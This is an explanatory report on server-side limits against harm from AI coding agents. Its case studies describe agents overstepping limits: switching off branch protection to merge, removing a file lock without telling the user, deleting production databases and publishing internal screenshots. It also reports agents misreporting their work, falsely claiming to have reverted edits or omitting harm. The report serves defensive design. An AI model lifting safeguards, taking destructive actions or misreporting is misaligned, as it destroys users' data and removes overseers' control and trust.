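| DynamoDB deletion protection | `dynamodb:UpdateTable` | Anyone who maintains the table | Yes | CloudTrail |
| Cloud SQL deletion protection | `cloudsql.instances.update` | Database administrators, project owners | Yes | Google's audit logs |
| Azure delete lock | `Microsoft.Authorization/locks/delete` | Subscription owners | Yes | Azure's activity log |
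| S3 versioning | `s3:PutBucketVersioning` | Storage administrators | Yes, but existing versions remain | CloudTrail |
| S3 MFA delete | The root user and a code from a separate device | The person who opened the account | Yes | CloudTrail |
| Soft delete on Google Cloud Storage | `storage.buckets.update` | Storage administrators | After about half a minute, and only for later deletions | Google's audit logs |
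| S3 lock in governance mode | `s3:BypassGovernanceRetention` | Anyone with full rights over S3 | Yes | CloudTrail, if the company logs calls on individual files |
| S3 lock in compliance mode | Deleting the whole AWS account | The root user | No | Not applicable |
| AWS service or resource control policy | `organizations:DetachPolicy` or `organizations:UpdatePolicy` in the management account | A platform team, or the founder | Yes | CloudTrail in the management account |
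| Google deny policy | Deny Admin role | Organization administrators | Within minutes | Google's audit logs |
| Google organization policy | Organization Policy Administrator role | Organization administrators | Within minutes | Google's audit logs |
| Google project lien | `resourcemanager.projects.updateLiens` | Project owners | Yes | Google's audit logs |
| Azure denyAction rule | `Microsoft.Authorization/policyExemptions/write` | Subscription owners | Within minutes | Azure's activity log |
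| npm publishing settings | Maintainer access and a second factor | The package's maintainers | Yes | Unclear |
| Ban on replacing a published version | Nothing | Nobody | No | Not applicable |

Every change that an ordinary administrator can make takes effect too soon for a colleague to step in, so the logs are mainly useful afterwards. Even if an agent stops the company's own trail, AWS keeps a 90-day history of control-plane calls that nobody in the account can edit.

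Some of these permissions also cover routine work. `rds:ModifyDBInstance` allows someone to resize a database as well as turn off its deletion protection, so a company may grant it to people who aren't allowed to delete databases. An agent with such a credential could turn off deletion protection but couldn't then delete the database. An agent could do both with a broader credential, such as an administrator's.

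### Why developers often hold both rights

Whoever creates a GitHub organization becomes its owner, and whoever opens an AWS account has its root login. In a three-person company, one developer has often done both and also runs agents.

*Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes such a company, Bashi AI, a London start-up that makes credit-analysis software. Its engineering team consists of Manji, the technical lead, and two engineers. Manji ran many Claude Code sessions in parallel, mostly through a personal GitHub account that could approve changes, merge them and administer branch protection. None of the agents had its own GitHub identity.

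Infrastructure code gives an agent another way to change a limit. In a Terraform file, deletion protection on an RDS database is a single line, `deletion_protection = true`. Suppose Ana asks her agent to make a change that requires replacing the database. AWS blocks the deletion of the old one, the deployment fails, and Ana asks the agent to fix it. The line that caused the failure is in a file the agent is already editing, and setting the value to `false` looks like an ordinary fix.

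If the agent can merge an edit to a Terraform file that turns off deletion protection, the deployment system will apply the change with its own credential, so the agent doesn't need any cloud permissions. Terraform's `prevent_destroy` setting is a client-side check in the same file, so an edit can remove it too. A team can reduce this risk by requiring a code owner's approval for changes to infrastructure files, or by using a service control policy that denies the deletion regardless of the file's settings.

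### Documented cases

Manji's study covers 786 pull requests that the company merged between July and October 2026, and compares GitHub's records with saved transcripts of agent sessions. On September 25, an agent session extended the review rule to administrators. About an hour later, another session removed that restriction. That session and its helper agents merged nine pull requests as administrators before restoring the restriction. Four days later, a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one pull request and restored the number ten seconds later. From September 30, during a security fix that the company had logged as an emergency, scripts switched enforcement off before individual merges and back on afterwards.

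Seventeen merges between September 28 and October 2 broke the company's rule that a change needs prior approval and a passing test. Thirteen received approval afterwards and four never did. Every change to branch protection that Manji found in the transcripts came from an agent session, although the transcripts can't show changes made on GitHub's website.

The case is unusually well documented, and it shows that an inherited credential is enough to suspend a review rule for a few seconds at a time. A daily scan of the settings would probably have found the rule switched on every time. The case doesn't show that the agents acted against anyone's wishes, because Manji kept no record of which decisions a person had made, and the emergency entry suggests that somebody approved at least some of the switching.

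The records were also weaker than the table suggests. The company's GitHub plan didn't include API access to the audit log, so Manji reconstructed the history from the transcripts and a change log that agents had helped write. Manji directed the agents, chose which incidents to record, and wrote the paper with AI assistance. No outside auditor has checked the evidence.

The same study contains the best-documented example of agents merging changes despite a failing required check. On October 1, a merge script that an agent session was running recorded four merges as having passed their tests. Three had failed the required test, and the fourth had no test run that started before the merge. Enforcement was off, so the script was the only check, and it read the pull request's overall status instead of the required test's result. The cause was a fault in the script rather than deliberate evasion.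 The failing test depended on the date and was also failing on main that day, so the changes may have been fine.

A separate report of such a merge has much thinner public detail. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, rebuilt 96 reported agent incidents offline and list "Merge past a failing required check" as one of them. Their paper doesn't name the agent or the company, or explain how the merge got past the check. On GitHub, this could happen because the account was exempt, because someone had turned the rule off, or because a program had falsely reported a success. Only the second would be a case of switching off a limit. (Current agents didn't repeat the merge in the replication, which a later section covers.)

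*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) describes a clearer case of an agent removing an obstacle, though on a local file instead of a service. During a large refactor, the agent found that a file it was going to edit was read-only. It had a policy on protected files in its context and recognized the lock, but it removed the lock and edited the file without telling the user. In another example, an agent checked the file's permissions once, told the user about the block and waited. The audit counts the behaviour only if an edit is refused and the agent then changes the protection to complete it, so an agent that continues after the user unlocks the file isn't counted.

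*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, lists 44 cases in which agents knowingly acted against a user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and tried to deceive someone. None of the agents took effective steps to disable monitoring or erase logs, which suggests that a record of changed settings would usually survive. But 18 of the cases come from METR's own tests, which it selected for interest, and most of the rest come from what AI companies chose to publish. The catalogue therefore can't show how often agents behave this way, and METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents.

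### Does a removable limit count as a boundary?

Some developers argue that a limit the agent can switch off isn't a boundary. If the agent's credential can lift the limit, whether it holds depends on what the model decides to do, as with a written instruction. Written instructions have failed at Bashi AI, where an agent that was told to do research and take no action merged two pull requests.

Meiklejohn (2026), in *Opt-In Isn't a Guardrail*, reaches a similar conclusion about optional checks. A solo developer, he required every pull request to include a file stating its scope and risk and pointing to test evidence, but part of the check ran only on machines where someone had installed it. Agents skipped, broke or bypassed the requirement nine times in a few weeks, and most of his fixes were more instructions or more optional scripts. His case doesn't test an active server-side limit, but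 it shows how little a check achieves when the agent can choose whether to run it.

The opposing argument is that most losses come from a single mistaken call, which a removable limit stops just as well as a permanent one. Anthropic's internal log of its agents' misbehaviour includes cases where an agent deleted remote branches after misreading an instruction and where others attempted migrations on a production database. Anthropic attributes these cases to overeager agents taking initiative the user hadn't intended.

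Wang and colleagues' counts give this argument some support. Of 72 incidents that caused real-world harm, they attribute 23 to an action on the wrong target and 21 to a high-impact action that nobody had checked. Only 17 involved an agent leaving its scope or breaking an explicit instruction. But these labels describe why the agent made the harmful call, and most reports can't show what it would have done if the service had refused it.

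Whether such a limit works depends on how the agent responds to a refusal. Suppose an agent means to delete a test database but sends the production database's name by mistake. AWS refuses because deletion protection is on. If the agent then notices the wrong name or asks Ana what to do, the limit has worked, even though Ana's credential could have lifted it. If the agent instead treats the refusal as an obstacle, it turns the protection off and tries again, and the limit has only added a call before the deletion.

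The two kinds of behaviour can also occur together. An agent that mistakes the production database for one left over from a test has no reason to stop when AWS refuses to delete it. The agent would expect an old database to have a forgotten protection flag, and an error message like DynamoDB's even includes the next step. It can therefore switch off the protection and delete the database through an honest mistake.

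Warning an agent about the danger doesn't always stop it. In 42 of the 208 harmful sessions that Wang and colleagues examined closely, the agent usually repeated the harmful step even with a warning immediately before it. The agents received a warning rather than a refusal, and the sessions had already gone wrong, so the result doesn't show what share of agents would switch off a limit. It does suggest that some wouldn't stop just because they understood the risk.

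An invented example shows why both sides have a point. Suppose an agent mistakenly tries to delete ten databases in a year. A removable limit blocks each attempt, but each time the agent has an independent 5% chance of lifting the limit and continuing. The limit reduces the expected loss from ten databases to 0.5, but the chance of losing at least one is still 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

A removable limit is therefore well worth having, and it may be enough for something the team can restore, such as a branch or a database with good backups. But even one failure is unacceptable for the last remaining backup, so the team needs a limit there that the agent's credential can't lift.

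### Separate administration

The simplest way to stop an agent from removing a limit is to give the right to change it to an account or role that the agent can't use. AWS organizations work this way if the management account's credentials stay off developers' machines. A small team can get much of the benefit on GitHub by giving the agent its own account with write access and keeping the administrator's login out of its reach. GitHub's custom role for bypassing branch protection suits someone who has to merge urgent fixes but doesn't need to edit the rules, though an agent with that person's token could bypass the protection too.

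A team should also check for indirect ways to remove the limit. In the new service for projects described earlier, AWS applies a policy that blocks changes to billing and contact details, among other things. Unlike the ban on leaving the organization, this policy disappears when the customer activates advanced features. An agent that could activate those features could therefore remove the policy without having permission to edit it.

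Separation delays work whenever the administrator is away, and it depends on people keeping the accounts apart. If Ana keeps a second, more powerful login in the browser on the same laptop, the agent may be able to use that too. Manji recommends giving agents their own identities and letting only people change protection settings, but three days after the study ended, the company's agents were still using the lead's account.

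### Time locks

No credential in the account can remove or shorten a compliance-mode lock. As described earlier, if someone sets a lock for too long, nobody can correct it, and the storage bills and any conflict with erasure laws continue until it expires.

A milder limit would be a delay, such as 24 hours, before deletion protection turns off, so that a colleague could see the request and cancel it. Neither RDS nor Cloud SQL offers this. The delay would also hold up a team that had a good reason to delete a protected database.

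### Approval by a second person

A service can require a second person's approval before anyone lifts a limit. Azure's backup service offers this as an option called multi-user authorization. When it is on, an administrator who wants to turn off soft delete for backups also needs permission on a separate resource, which a different person should own. The protection fails if one developer has both permissions.

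Requiring a second approval also fails if an agent can supply it. From October 3, Bashi AI left enforcement on, and all 263 merges into main by people or their agents had an approval from an account other than the author's. But for 71 of them, the only such approval came from an agent session using Manji's account. In some cases the agent may have been passing on Manji's decision, but neither GitHub's records nor the transcripts show which.

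Giving agents their own accounts doesn't fully solve this, because on GitHub the permission to open pull requests also allows an account to review them. Manji suggests requiring a code owner's approval and listing only people as code owners. According to GitHub, a ruleset can also require approvals from up to 15 named teams, so a company could require one from a team with no agents in it. Required team approvals aren't available for repositories that belong to a single user, and neither method works if an agent can use the account of someone whose approval counts.

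The rule adds waiting and reviewing. After it took effect at Bashi AI, GitHub dismissed approvals on 84 of 332 pull requests because a later commit had changed the code, and reviewers had to approve 83 of those pull requests again before the merge. One engineer described approving an unchanged diff again as "close to zero effort". The median time from opening a pull request to merging it rose from 1 hour to 21.7 hours, but the company changed its tests and merging process in the same weeks, so the review rule may account for only part of the increase.

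### Proof of human presence

Some services require evidence that a person is present, such as a touch on a security key or a code from a phone. This works best when the check happens at the time of the dangerous call, as it does with S3's MFA delete and when a maintainer approves a staged release on npm.

A check at sign-in is weaker. An AWS policy can deny a call unless the caller used multi-factor authentication, but the condition `aws:MultiFactorAuthPresent` only tests whether the caller did so when the session began. If Ana signs in with her security key at 9:00, an agent using her session at 11:00 meets the condition. A company can also limit the time since authentication, for example to five minutes, which reduces the risk but makes Ana authenticate more often.

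Proof of presence also makes unattended jobs impossible. It shows only that a person took part, and people who see the same request many times a day may stop reading it, as the high acceptance rate for Claude Code's permission prompts suggests.

### Lockout

A limit that nobody can lift quickly can make an emergency worse. Meiklejohn's app, which people use to chat during live concerts, began showing blank pages during one. Undoing the faulty change through a pull request would have meant waiting about ten minutes for his own checks, so he rolled back three releases directly at his hosting company. The checks had approved the faulty code because none of them tested whether the page displayed properly. Another time, an agent's fix to the checks made every push fail, including pushes that would have repaired the checks.

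People may also remove a limit because it is too strict. In June 2026, contributors to QGIS, an open-source mapping program, complained that unrelated test failures were blocking pull requests that reviewers had already approved. Dawson (2026), in *Rights to merge Pull Request even if CI is red*, replied that all the build and test rules were now off. One contributor had asked to turn them off only until the project's tests became more reliable, but in the meantime the rules no longer stopped a person or an agent from merging broken code.

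Teams therefore need to set up an emergency route in advance. Meiklejohn's was the hosting company's rollback function, which an agent with his login there could also have used. A recovery role is safer if its credential is kept off machines with agents. At least two people should be able to use the role, in case one is unavailable or loses a security key, and the team should test it periodically. Any use of it should alert everyone else on the team, so that any rule suspended for the emergency gets turned back on.

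## Agent harms that server-side limits do not stop

A service can check only what a request contains, such as the account that sent it, the action and the resource, and this doesn't include the reason for the request. If an agent makes a call that the developer is allowed to make, but on the wrong data or for a bad reason, the service handles it like any other call.

*The Vulnerability With No CVE* (Salomon, Shaked and Noga, 2026) describes a team on which three developers ran coding agents with approval prompts turned off, on machines that held credentials for production databases. During ordinary debugging, two of the agents sent DROP TABLE commands to production. The company lost no production data because both tables were scratch tables that a developer had recently created and meant to rebuild. But no safeguard in place could have distinguished a scratch table from a critical one before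 the command ran.

The account is anonymized, and its authors work for Bluebear Security, which develops security technology for coding agents. They reconstructed the events from agent settings, session records and database logs that they can't release. They don't claim the case shows how common such events are.

The team could have kept scratch tables in a separate schema (a named group of tables), and an administrator could then have let developers' logins drop tables only there. This works because "scratch" is a fixed category that somebody can define in advance. Many of the harms below depend on details of the task that are much harder to write down as a permission.

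### Reading and disclosing data

Most of the limits described so far restrict changing or deleting data. Read access is more common, and developers often have a lot of it.

In one of the incidents that Wang and colleagues rebuilt offline, an OpenAI agent had got into the Australian government's health portals, including one for Medicare statistics. The government began investigating in September 2026. In the replication, agents running on five current models used a sign-in saved in the browser to enter the portal's restricted area in 14 of 15 sessions. A portal that checks only whether the session is valid would treat those visits as the account holder's own.

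An agent can disclose sensitive data without sending any request to the company's own services. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) confirmed 547 safety failures among problems that users of coding tools had reported on GitHub. In one, an agent trying to fix a connection error searched a file on the developer's machine, and production secrets ended up in the logs of an outside API. The outside service had no reason to refuse the request.

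If a customer's medical history leaks, the team can't withdraw it from whoever has a copy. It also can't replace the history the way it can replace a leaked password once it learns of the leak. Backups and delayed deletion don't undo the leak, just as they don't undo the publication of a package.

### Screenshots in public repositories

The security company Glow reported on September 29, 2026, that coding agents had been publishing internal screenshots on GitHub. Glow's *PixelLeak* counts more than 13,000 images from developers at over 300 organizations, in more than 900 repositories.

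In these cases, developers asked an agent to change part of a user interface and show reviewers how it looked before and after. A person can add images to a pull request on GitHub's website, but GitHub's command-line tool had no such function, so some agents put the images in a public repository and linked to them.

Glow reproduced this with Claude Code and the Opus 5 model on a version of Minesweeper. The agent reasoned that reviewers wouldn't be able to see images stored in the private repository. It also understood that the project should contain only its one existing file, "so I created a new public repo", it wrote. Creating it satisfied both constraints, which were reasonable.

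Published screenshots from a manufacturer with more than 100,000 employees showed a utility company's billing records and were still online when Glow contacted the manufacturer. A financial services firm exposed its treasury console and a withdrawal screen for a named client. At a software vendor, over a dozen agents saved the workaround as a reusable skill within a week. They uploaded more than a thousand screenshots and recordings, some of features months from release.

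In 93% of cases, the images were in a repository an employee had created under their own username. A company's rulesets apply to repositories in its own organization, but GitHub lets every personal account own unlimited public repositories. The agent had permission for each call, and a security team that audited only its own organization would have found nothing.

Glow, which sells security products, hasn't explained how it found or counted the images, or whether outsiders obtained them, according to Mynavi News' *AIエージェントがスクショ1万3000枚を公開リポジトリにアップロード* (2026). Wang and colleagues also tried to reproduce the leak with two shipped products, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Claude Code with an older model than Glow's. Neither leaked anything in three sessions. That is weak evidence against Glow's account, because a product that leaks in a third of sessions would still leak nothing in three sessions 30%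 of the time.

Help Net Security's *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (2026) quotes Glow's main advice on prevention, which is a client-side check: configure agents so that they don't work unattended. GitHub may have done more by removing the reason for the workaround. On September 1, it added an option to its command-line tool that lets users and agents attach files to pull requests. The option isn't available in older versions of the tool or to companies that run GitHub on their own servers.

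### Wrong writes, large bills and local files

An agent can destroy production data while following good practice. Wang and colleagues rebuilt an incident at Replit, a coding platform, as a project whose tests used the production database. The test setup recreated one of the tables, so an agent that ran the tests to check its bug fix wiped 1,206 production records. The database login had permission to recreate the table, and the server could not detect that the command came from a test.

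A wrong change to existing rows can be harder to undo than a deletion. Suppose Ana asks her agent to cancel abandoned orders in the online shop, and at 10:00 the agent's command also cancels 300 paid orders. Nobody notices until 16:00. The automated backups can restore the database to its state just before 10:00, but the shop would lose the 2,400 orders it has taken since then. The team therefore has to restore the backup to a separate database and use it to correct the 300 rows, without overwriting any legitimate changes made to them since.

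An agent can cause financial harm without damaging any data. In another of Al Hasan and Biswas's cases, a developer asked Claude Code to set up Azure resources for a 35-megabyte development dataset. The agent didn't check the size of the data or the prices. It chose a database that cost $375 a month and created duplicates of other services. Six months later the developer received a bill for $2,400, including about $2,250 for the database. The whole setup should have cost roughly $30. Azure didn't block the requests because the account was allowed to create everything the agent requested.

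An agent can damage local files without contacting a service, and a server-side limit protects only the copies that have reached the server. Al Hasan and Biswas describe an agent that deleted 3,421 lines of working code and replaced them with code that didn't work, destroying 23 days of work. If a developer pushes each day's work to a protected branch, such an accident destroys at most one day's work.

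Agents can also put files in cloud storage at risk. In one reported incident, an agent reorganized documents whose contents Apple's iCloud had moved off the machine, leaving empty placeholders. The agent copied the placeholders and then deleted the originals. Copying before deleting is normally sensible. Wang and colleagues tested two products, and both made the same mistake in all three of their sessions.

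### What an approval is worth

Faulty code does harm after someone merges it. Al Hasan and Biswas describe an agent that presented its code as ready for production when it contained 16 serious SQL injection flaws, which let outsiders send their own commands to a database. GitHub can require a person to approve such code, but it can't check whether that person understands it.

Studies differ widely on how often people review agents' pull requests. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by agents in public GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars, a measure of popularity. About 61% had no recorded review, and only other AI programs reviewed another 23%. People took part in reviewing the remaining 16%.

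In repositories with pull requests from both agents and people, a person took part in reviewing 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the people's. The low overall figure partly reflects which projects use agents, and many of those projects may rarely review any pull requests.

In these shared repositories, 26% of people's comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix a failing test, compared with under 2% of their comments on people's pull requests. The remaining comments include serious criticism but also one-word replies such as "thanks", so their share overstates how much evaluation took place.

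*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that, in another set of public repositories, developers merged more than half of agents' accepted pull requests without any human review in mid-2025. By early 2026, that share had fallen to about 14%, similar to the share for people's pull requests. The paper also cites a study that found the opposite trend among individual reviewers, who approved more and commented less as they got used to agents.

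| Measure | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| A person took part in the review (Duma and colleagues, all repositories) | 16% | Not measured |
| A person took part in the review (Duma and colleagues, shared repositories) | 30% | 31% |
| Merged without human review (Agarwal and colleagues) | Over 50% in mid-2025, near 14% by early 2026 | About 14% |
| Examined only by the responsible developer (Agarwal and colleagues) | 40.1% | 21.5% |

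Definitions explain some of the disagreement. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) draws on the same dataset as Duma and colleagues but covers only closed pull requests in repositories with at least 500 stars. Of the 11,048 pull requests by agents, just 11% had no human comment. Counting comments is a much looser standard than counting reviews, and popular projects probably have more people watching.

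In Agarwal and colleagues' data, the developer who had started the agent was the only person to examine 40.1% of agents' pull requests. Agents' work gets more independent review than people's if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author. As described earlier, GitHub treats the developer as the author when an agent uses an inherited credential, so a required review would still have to come from a second account.

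Agents' pull requests are also merged several times faster than people's, according to Agarwal and colleagues. Speed alone doesn't show that reviewers were careless, since small changes take less time to check. Some evidence suggests that reviewers sometimes work harder on AI-generated code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

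None of these figures measures how many faults reviewers miss. Measuring that would require code with known faults, or a way to trace later failures back to the reviews that missed them. Earlier research summarized by Agarwal and colleagues found that reviewing depends on limited attention and that the size and spread of a change affect how well reviewers find defects. Agents make this problem worse because they can produce a large change in minutes.

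Reviewers can also be misled if they rely on the agent's description of its work. In Wang and colleagues' replications, Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in its final message in 77 of 136 harmful sessions, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 18 of 49. Al Hasan and Biswas describe an agent that was told to add code without changing existing code. It edited a configuration file anyway, then falsely claimed to have reversed the edit. GitHub builds a pull request's list of changes from the commits, so a reviewer who reads that list would see the edit whatever the agent claimed.

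A required approval therefore stops a faulty change only if the reviewer reads the code and finds the fault. Suppose agents submit 100 faulty pull requests, and reviewers read 60 of them properly and find the fault in half of those. The approval rule stops 30, and GitHub records a valid approval for the other 70. Reviewers are probably best at catching mistakes that stand out in the list of changes, such as a deleted folder, and worst at catching code that looks right but fails only in unusual conditions. Smaller pull requests would probably increase both the share that reviewers read properly and the share of those in which they find the fault. A second required approval helps only if the second person also reads the code.

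### Controls that narrow these harms

Many of these examples arguably involve overly broad permissions. Services offer controls besides deletion flags and branch rules, and some of them would have prevented the cases above.

**Read-only roles.** Salomon and colleagues recommend that developers have read-only access to production by default and get more access temporarily when a task requires it. They also recommend a further authorization before any command that changes the structure of a production database. A read-only login would have blocked both DROP TABLE commands and the tests that wiped the Replit rebuild's records, but it would also have interrupted two developers who were doing nothing wrong. Once a developer has the extra access, an agent on the same laptop has it too until it expires.

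Read-only access does nothing to prevent disclosure, because the login can still read every table it could read before.

**Row-level security.** Some databases can add a condition to every query from a given login, so that the login can reach only certain rows. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, the shop could write:

```sql
ALTER TABLE customers ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
CREATE POLICY test_rows ON customers
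  TO developer USING (is_test);
```

If this is the table's only policy, the "developer" login can read and change only the rows marked as test customers. An agent that sends `SELECT * FROM customers` gets only the test customers, without an error. But by default PostgreSQL exempts a table's owner from these policies, and the login that runs migrations usually owns the tables. If that login is on Ana's laptop, her agent can use it to read every row.

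**Network limits.** A company can make its production database accept connections only from its own servers, which stops an agent on a laptop even if the agent has the password. The limit no longer stops the agent once the developer opens an approved connection to the company's network, because the agent can use the same connection.

A company can also restrict where its laptops send data. This isn't strictly a server-side limit, and it wouldn't have prevented most of the leaks Glow found, because the screenshots went to GitHub, which these companies' developers needed for work.

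**Rules on public repositories.** OpenSSF's *non_admins_can_create_public_repositories* advises organizations to let only administrators create public repositories. GitHub's *Restricting repository creation in your organization* says this setting exempts organization owners and doesn't stop anyone from making an existing private repository public, which needs a separate restriction. The setting also covers only the organization's own repositories, so it wouldn't have affected the 93% of cases in employees' accounts.

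Managed user accounts come closer to a solution. A company on GitHub's Enterprise Cloud plan can create its employees' accounts, and these accounts can't create public content or contribute to repositories outside the enterprise. GitHub would have blocked an attempt to create a public repository from such an account. However, a developer who also contributes to open-source projects needs a second, personal account. If both accounts are signed in on the same laptop, the agent can use the personal one.

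A hard spending cap would have stopped the Azure bill early. At $375 a month, the database cost about $12.50 a day, so a $50 cap would have taken effect after four days. A budget that only sends an alert helps only if somebody reads the alert. A company could also use Azure Policy's deny effect, described earlier, to refuse expensive database sizes in development accounts, which would have prevented the charge entirely.

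Hard caps are much less attractive in production, where a sudden rise in costs may mean that the product is selling well. The spending limit in AWS's new service for projects can also prolong an accident by blocking the restoration of a database.

| Harm | Most useful server-side control | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and disclosing data | Row-level security, network limits | Disclosure of anything the task requires the agent to read |
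| Publishing internal material | Managed user accounts | Personal accounts on the same laptop, and other websites |
| Wrong but permitted writes | Read-only access by default | Mistakes while the agent has permission to write |
| Runaway spending | Caps, limits on resource sizes | Spending below the cap, and production systems without one |
| Damage to local files | None | Everything that hasn't reached a server |
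| Faulty code | Required review | Faults that reviewers don't notice |

These controls considerably limit what an agent can read, publish and spend, though they make work somewhat less convenient. They do not protect local files, which need a sandbox or frequent copies elsewhere, and required review does not stop harmful changes that the reviewer misses.

Server-side limits can't always stop an agent from writing incorrect data, because some tasks require the same permission that makes the mistake possible. If Ana asks her agent to correct customers' addresses, the agent must be able to change them. The shop can limit the agent to one column of one table, and even to a hundred rows, but the database cannot check whether a new address is the right one.

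## Deletions by coding agents: what the case reports show

A database server can't detect that a client has connected to the wrong address, but a cloud provider can refuse to delete a whole database, delay the deletion or keep a copy. Five incidents between July 2025 and July 2026 have been described publicly in enough detail to assess which of these measures would have helped. Most of the accounts come from the people and companies involved, some of whom wrote within a day or two of the loss.

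### PocketOS and a delay that covered only the dashboard

PocketOS is a small company that provides car rental firms with software for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's production database. The agent was part of Cursor, a code editor, and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the company's founder, Crane, reports that the agent was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system used for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, the disk on which Railway, the company's hosting provider, keeps a database. It looked for a token that would let it do so and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains with Railway's command-line tool. The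 agent then deleted the production volume with a single `volumeDelete` request to Railway's API. When asked to explain, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging.

Crane complains that every Railway token is "effectively root". In Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab disputes part of this. Railway offers tokens for a whole account, one workspace or one project, and a project token can be limited to one environment. Crane's was an account token, the broadest type. Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating tokens didn't make the difference obvious.

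A narrower token might not have prevented the deletion, though. The token types Abdelwahab lists mostly restrict where a token works, not what it can do there. A token limited to staging couldn't have deleted the production volume, but Crane presumably needed this one for the domains of live services, and a token that worked in production might still have been able to delete the volume.

Railway already had a suitable limit on its dashboard, where customers had 48 hours to undo a volume deletion. The same deletion through the API took effect at once, a difference described in Railway's documentation. Eleven days before the PocketOS incident, another customer lost a production database this way. In *Postgress volume lost*, antjanlaban (2026) describes trying to resolve a conflict between two volumes and deleting the wrong one with the same `volumeDelete` call. A Railway employee replied that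 the API "bypasses this safeguard" and that the deletion was permanent. The thread doesn't mention an agent.

Crane thought the backups had gone too, because Railway's documentation said that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. The newest backup he could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, the rental firms that were his customers had no record of the people arriving to collect cars, and Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data.

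Railway was able to recover the data. Abdelwahab explains that the API call had made the backups look unavailable on the dashboard, and that Railway also keeps offsite copies for disasters, whether or not the customer has set up backups. He doesn't specify which copy Railway used. TechRadar's *'It took 9 seconds'* reports that Railway's chief executive helped restore the data within an hour of stepping in, and Financial Express' *‘AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing’* adds that Crane later confirmed the recovery. With the data restored, the remaining damage was over a day of disruption and a great deal of manual work.

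The answer antjanlaban received therefore looks odd, because Railway may have been able to recover that database too if it kept offsite copies of every volume. The employee may just have been describing the API's guarantees. Neither side posted again before the thread closed automatically. PocketOS had a widely read post and the chief executive's attention, which most customers can't count on.

### What the extended delay covers

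Railway changed the API within days. According to Railway's *Changelog #0288*, volumes deleted through it now stay recoverable for 48 hours, as they do when deleted from the dashboard. Abdelwahab says that Railway now delays deletion of the backups too. If these delays had been in place on April 24, the agent's call would still have taken PocketOS offline, but Crane could have reversed the deletion that afternoon, since he noticed it quickly enough to contact Railway's chief executive within ten minutes.

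The customer can't shorten the delay. In *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, a user wanted to reinstall a service they had deleted, but the old volume still counted towards the plan's storage and blocked the new one. The reply was that there is no self-service way to force the deletion. An agent with the user's token therefore can't skip the waiting period either, which makes the delay a stronger protection than the deletion flags that an administrator's credential can turn off.

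However, the 48-hour window for restoring a deleted volume is short. *Need to recover Postgres* (2026) requests help with a database lost on Friday, April 3, but the window had already closed. In *Postgres DB Recovery*, shawn-gay (2026) asked for help within minutes of deleting the wrong volume, and Railway's automated reply pointed to a restoration link in the account's email. If an agent deletes a rarely used volume at six on a Friday evening, the team has until six on Sunday evening to notice the loss or read that email.

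The delay also does not cover commands sent to the database itself. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* describes a separate layer for those, which continuously copies the database's log of changes to a storage bucket so that a customer can restore the database to the moment before a table was dropped. An account token gives access to everything in the account, so an agent that holds one may be able to reach that bucket as well.

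Railway also has a feature called Guardrails, which lets a workspace's administrators disable certain actions for other members. At the time of Abdelwahab's post, it had two policies, one for public domains and one for public network proxies, and neither would have blocked a deletion.

### DataTalks.Club and an old inventory

On February 26, 2026, Alexey Grigorev lost the course platform of DataTalks.Club, which runs online courses in data engineering. The platform held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. His agent, Claude Code, had access to his AWS account and permission to run Terraform. *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, which he wrote as alexeyondata, gives an hour-by-hour account of the loss.

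Terraform keeps a list of the resources it manages in a state file. It compares this file with the description of the system to decide what to create or delete. Grigorev was adding a new website to the setup that already ran the course platform. Claude had advised him to keep the two separate, but sharing one setup saved him perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He had just changed computers and left the state file on the old one.

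At about ten in the evening, the agent ran Terraform without the state file, so Terraform treated the account as empty and began creating everything again. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources, stopped the run, and asked the agent to find and delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied his old Terraform folder to the new machine and pointed the agent to it. The agent unpacked the folder, replacing the current state file with the old one, which listed the real course platform.

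The agent had been deleting duplicates one at a time with AWS's command-line tool. It then wrote that it couldn't continue this way and would use `terraform destroy`, which deletes every resource listed in the state file. Grigorev found this logical and let the agent run the command. The database, the network and the servers behind the platform were gone by about eleven.

Deletion protection on the RDS database would have blocked that call. Grigorev turned it on the next day, both in AWS and in his Terraform files. He points out that anyone can still remove it from the command line. The agent might have done so that night, because it had just responded to a difficulty in the cleanup by choosing a much broader command. But Grigorev was following the output, and an error about a protected database might have made him ask why a duplicate created an hour earlier had any protection.

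The automated backups were deleted along with the database. AWS Support told Grigorev that the deletion request had explicitly included them, but found a snapshot that he couldn't see in his account. The restore finished 24 hours after the deletion, and the recovered table of course answers had 1,943,200 rows. He had upgraded his support plan at midnight to get a faster response, which adds about 10% to his AWS bill.

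Manual snapshots that Terraform didn't manage would have survived `terraform destroy`, although the agent could probably have used its credential to delete them in a separate call. Grigorev now keeps backups outside Terraform. Every night a script restores the latest automated backup to a new database and runs a simple query, which tests the backup and leaves him a recent replica. His agents no longer run Terraform commands.

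### Kiro and a role with too many rights
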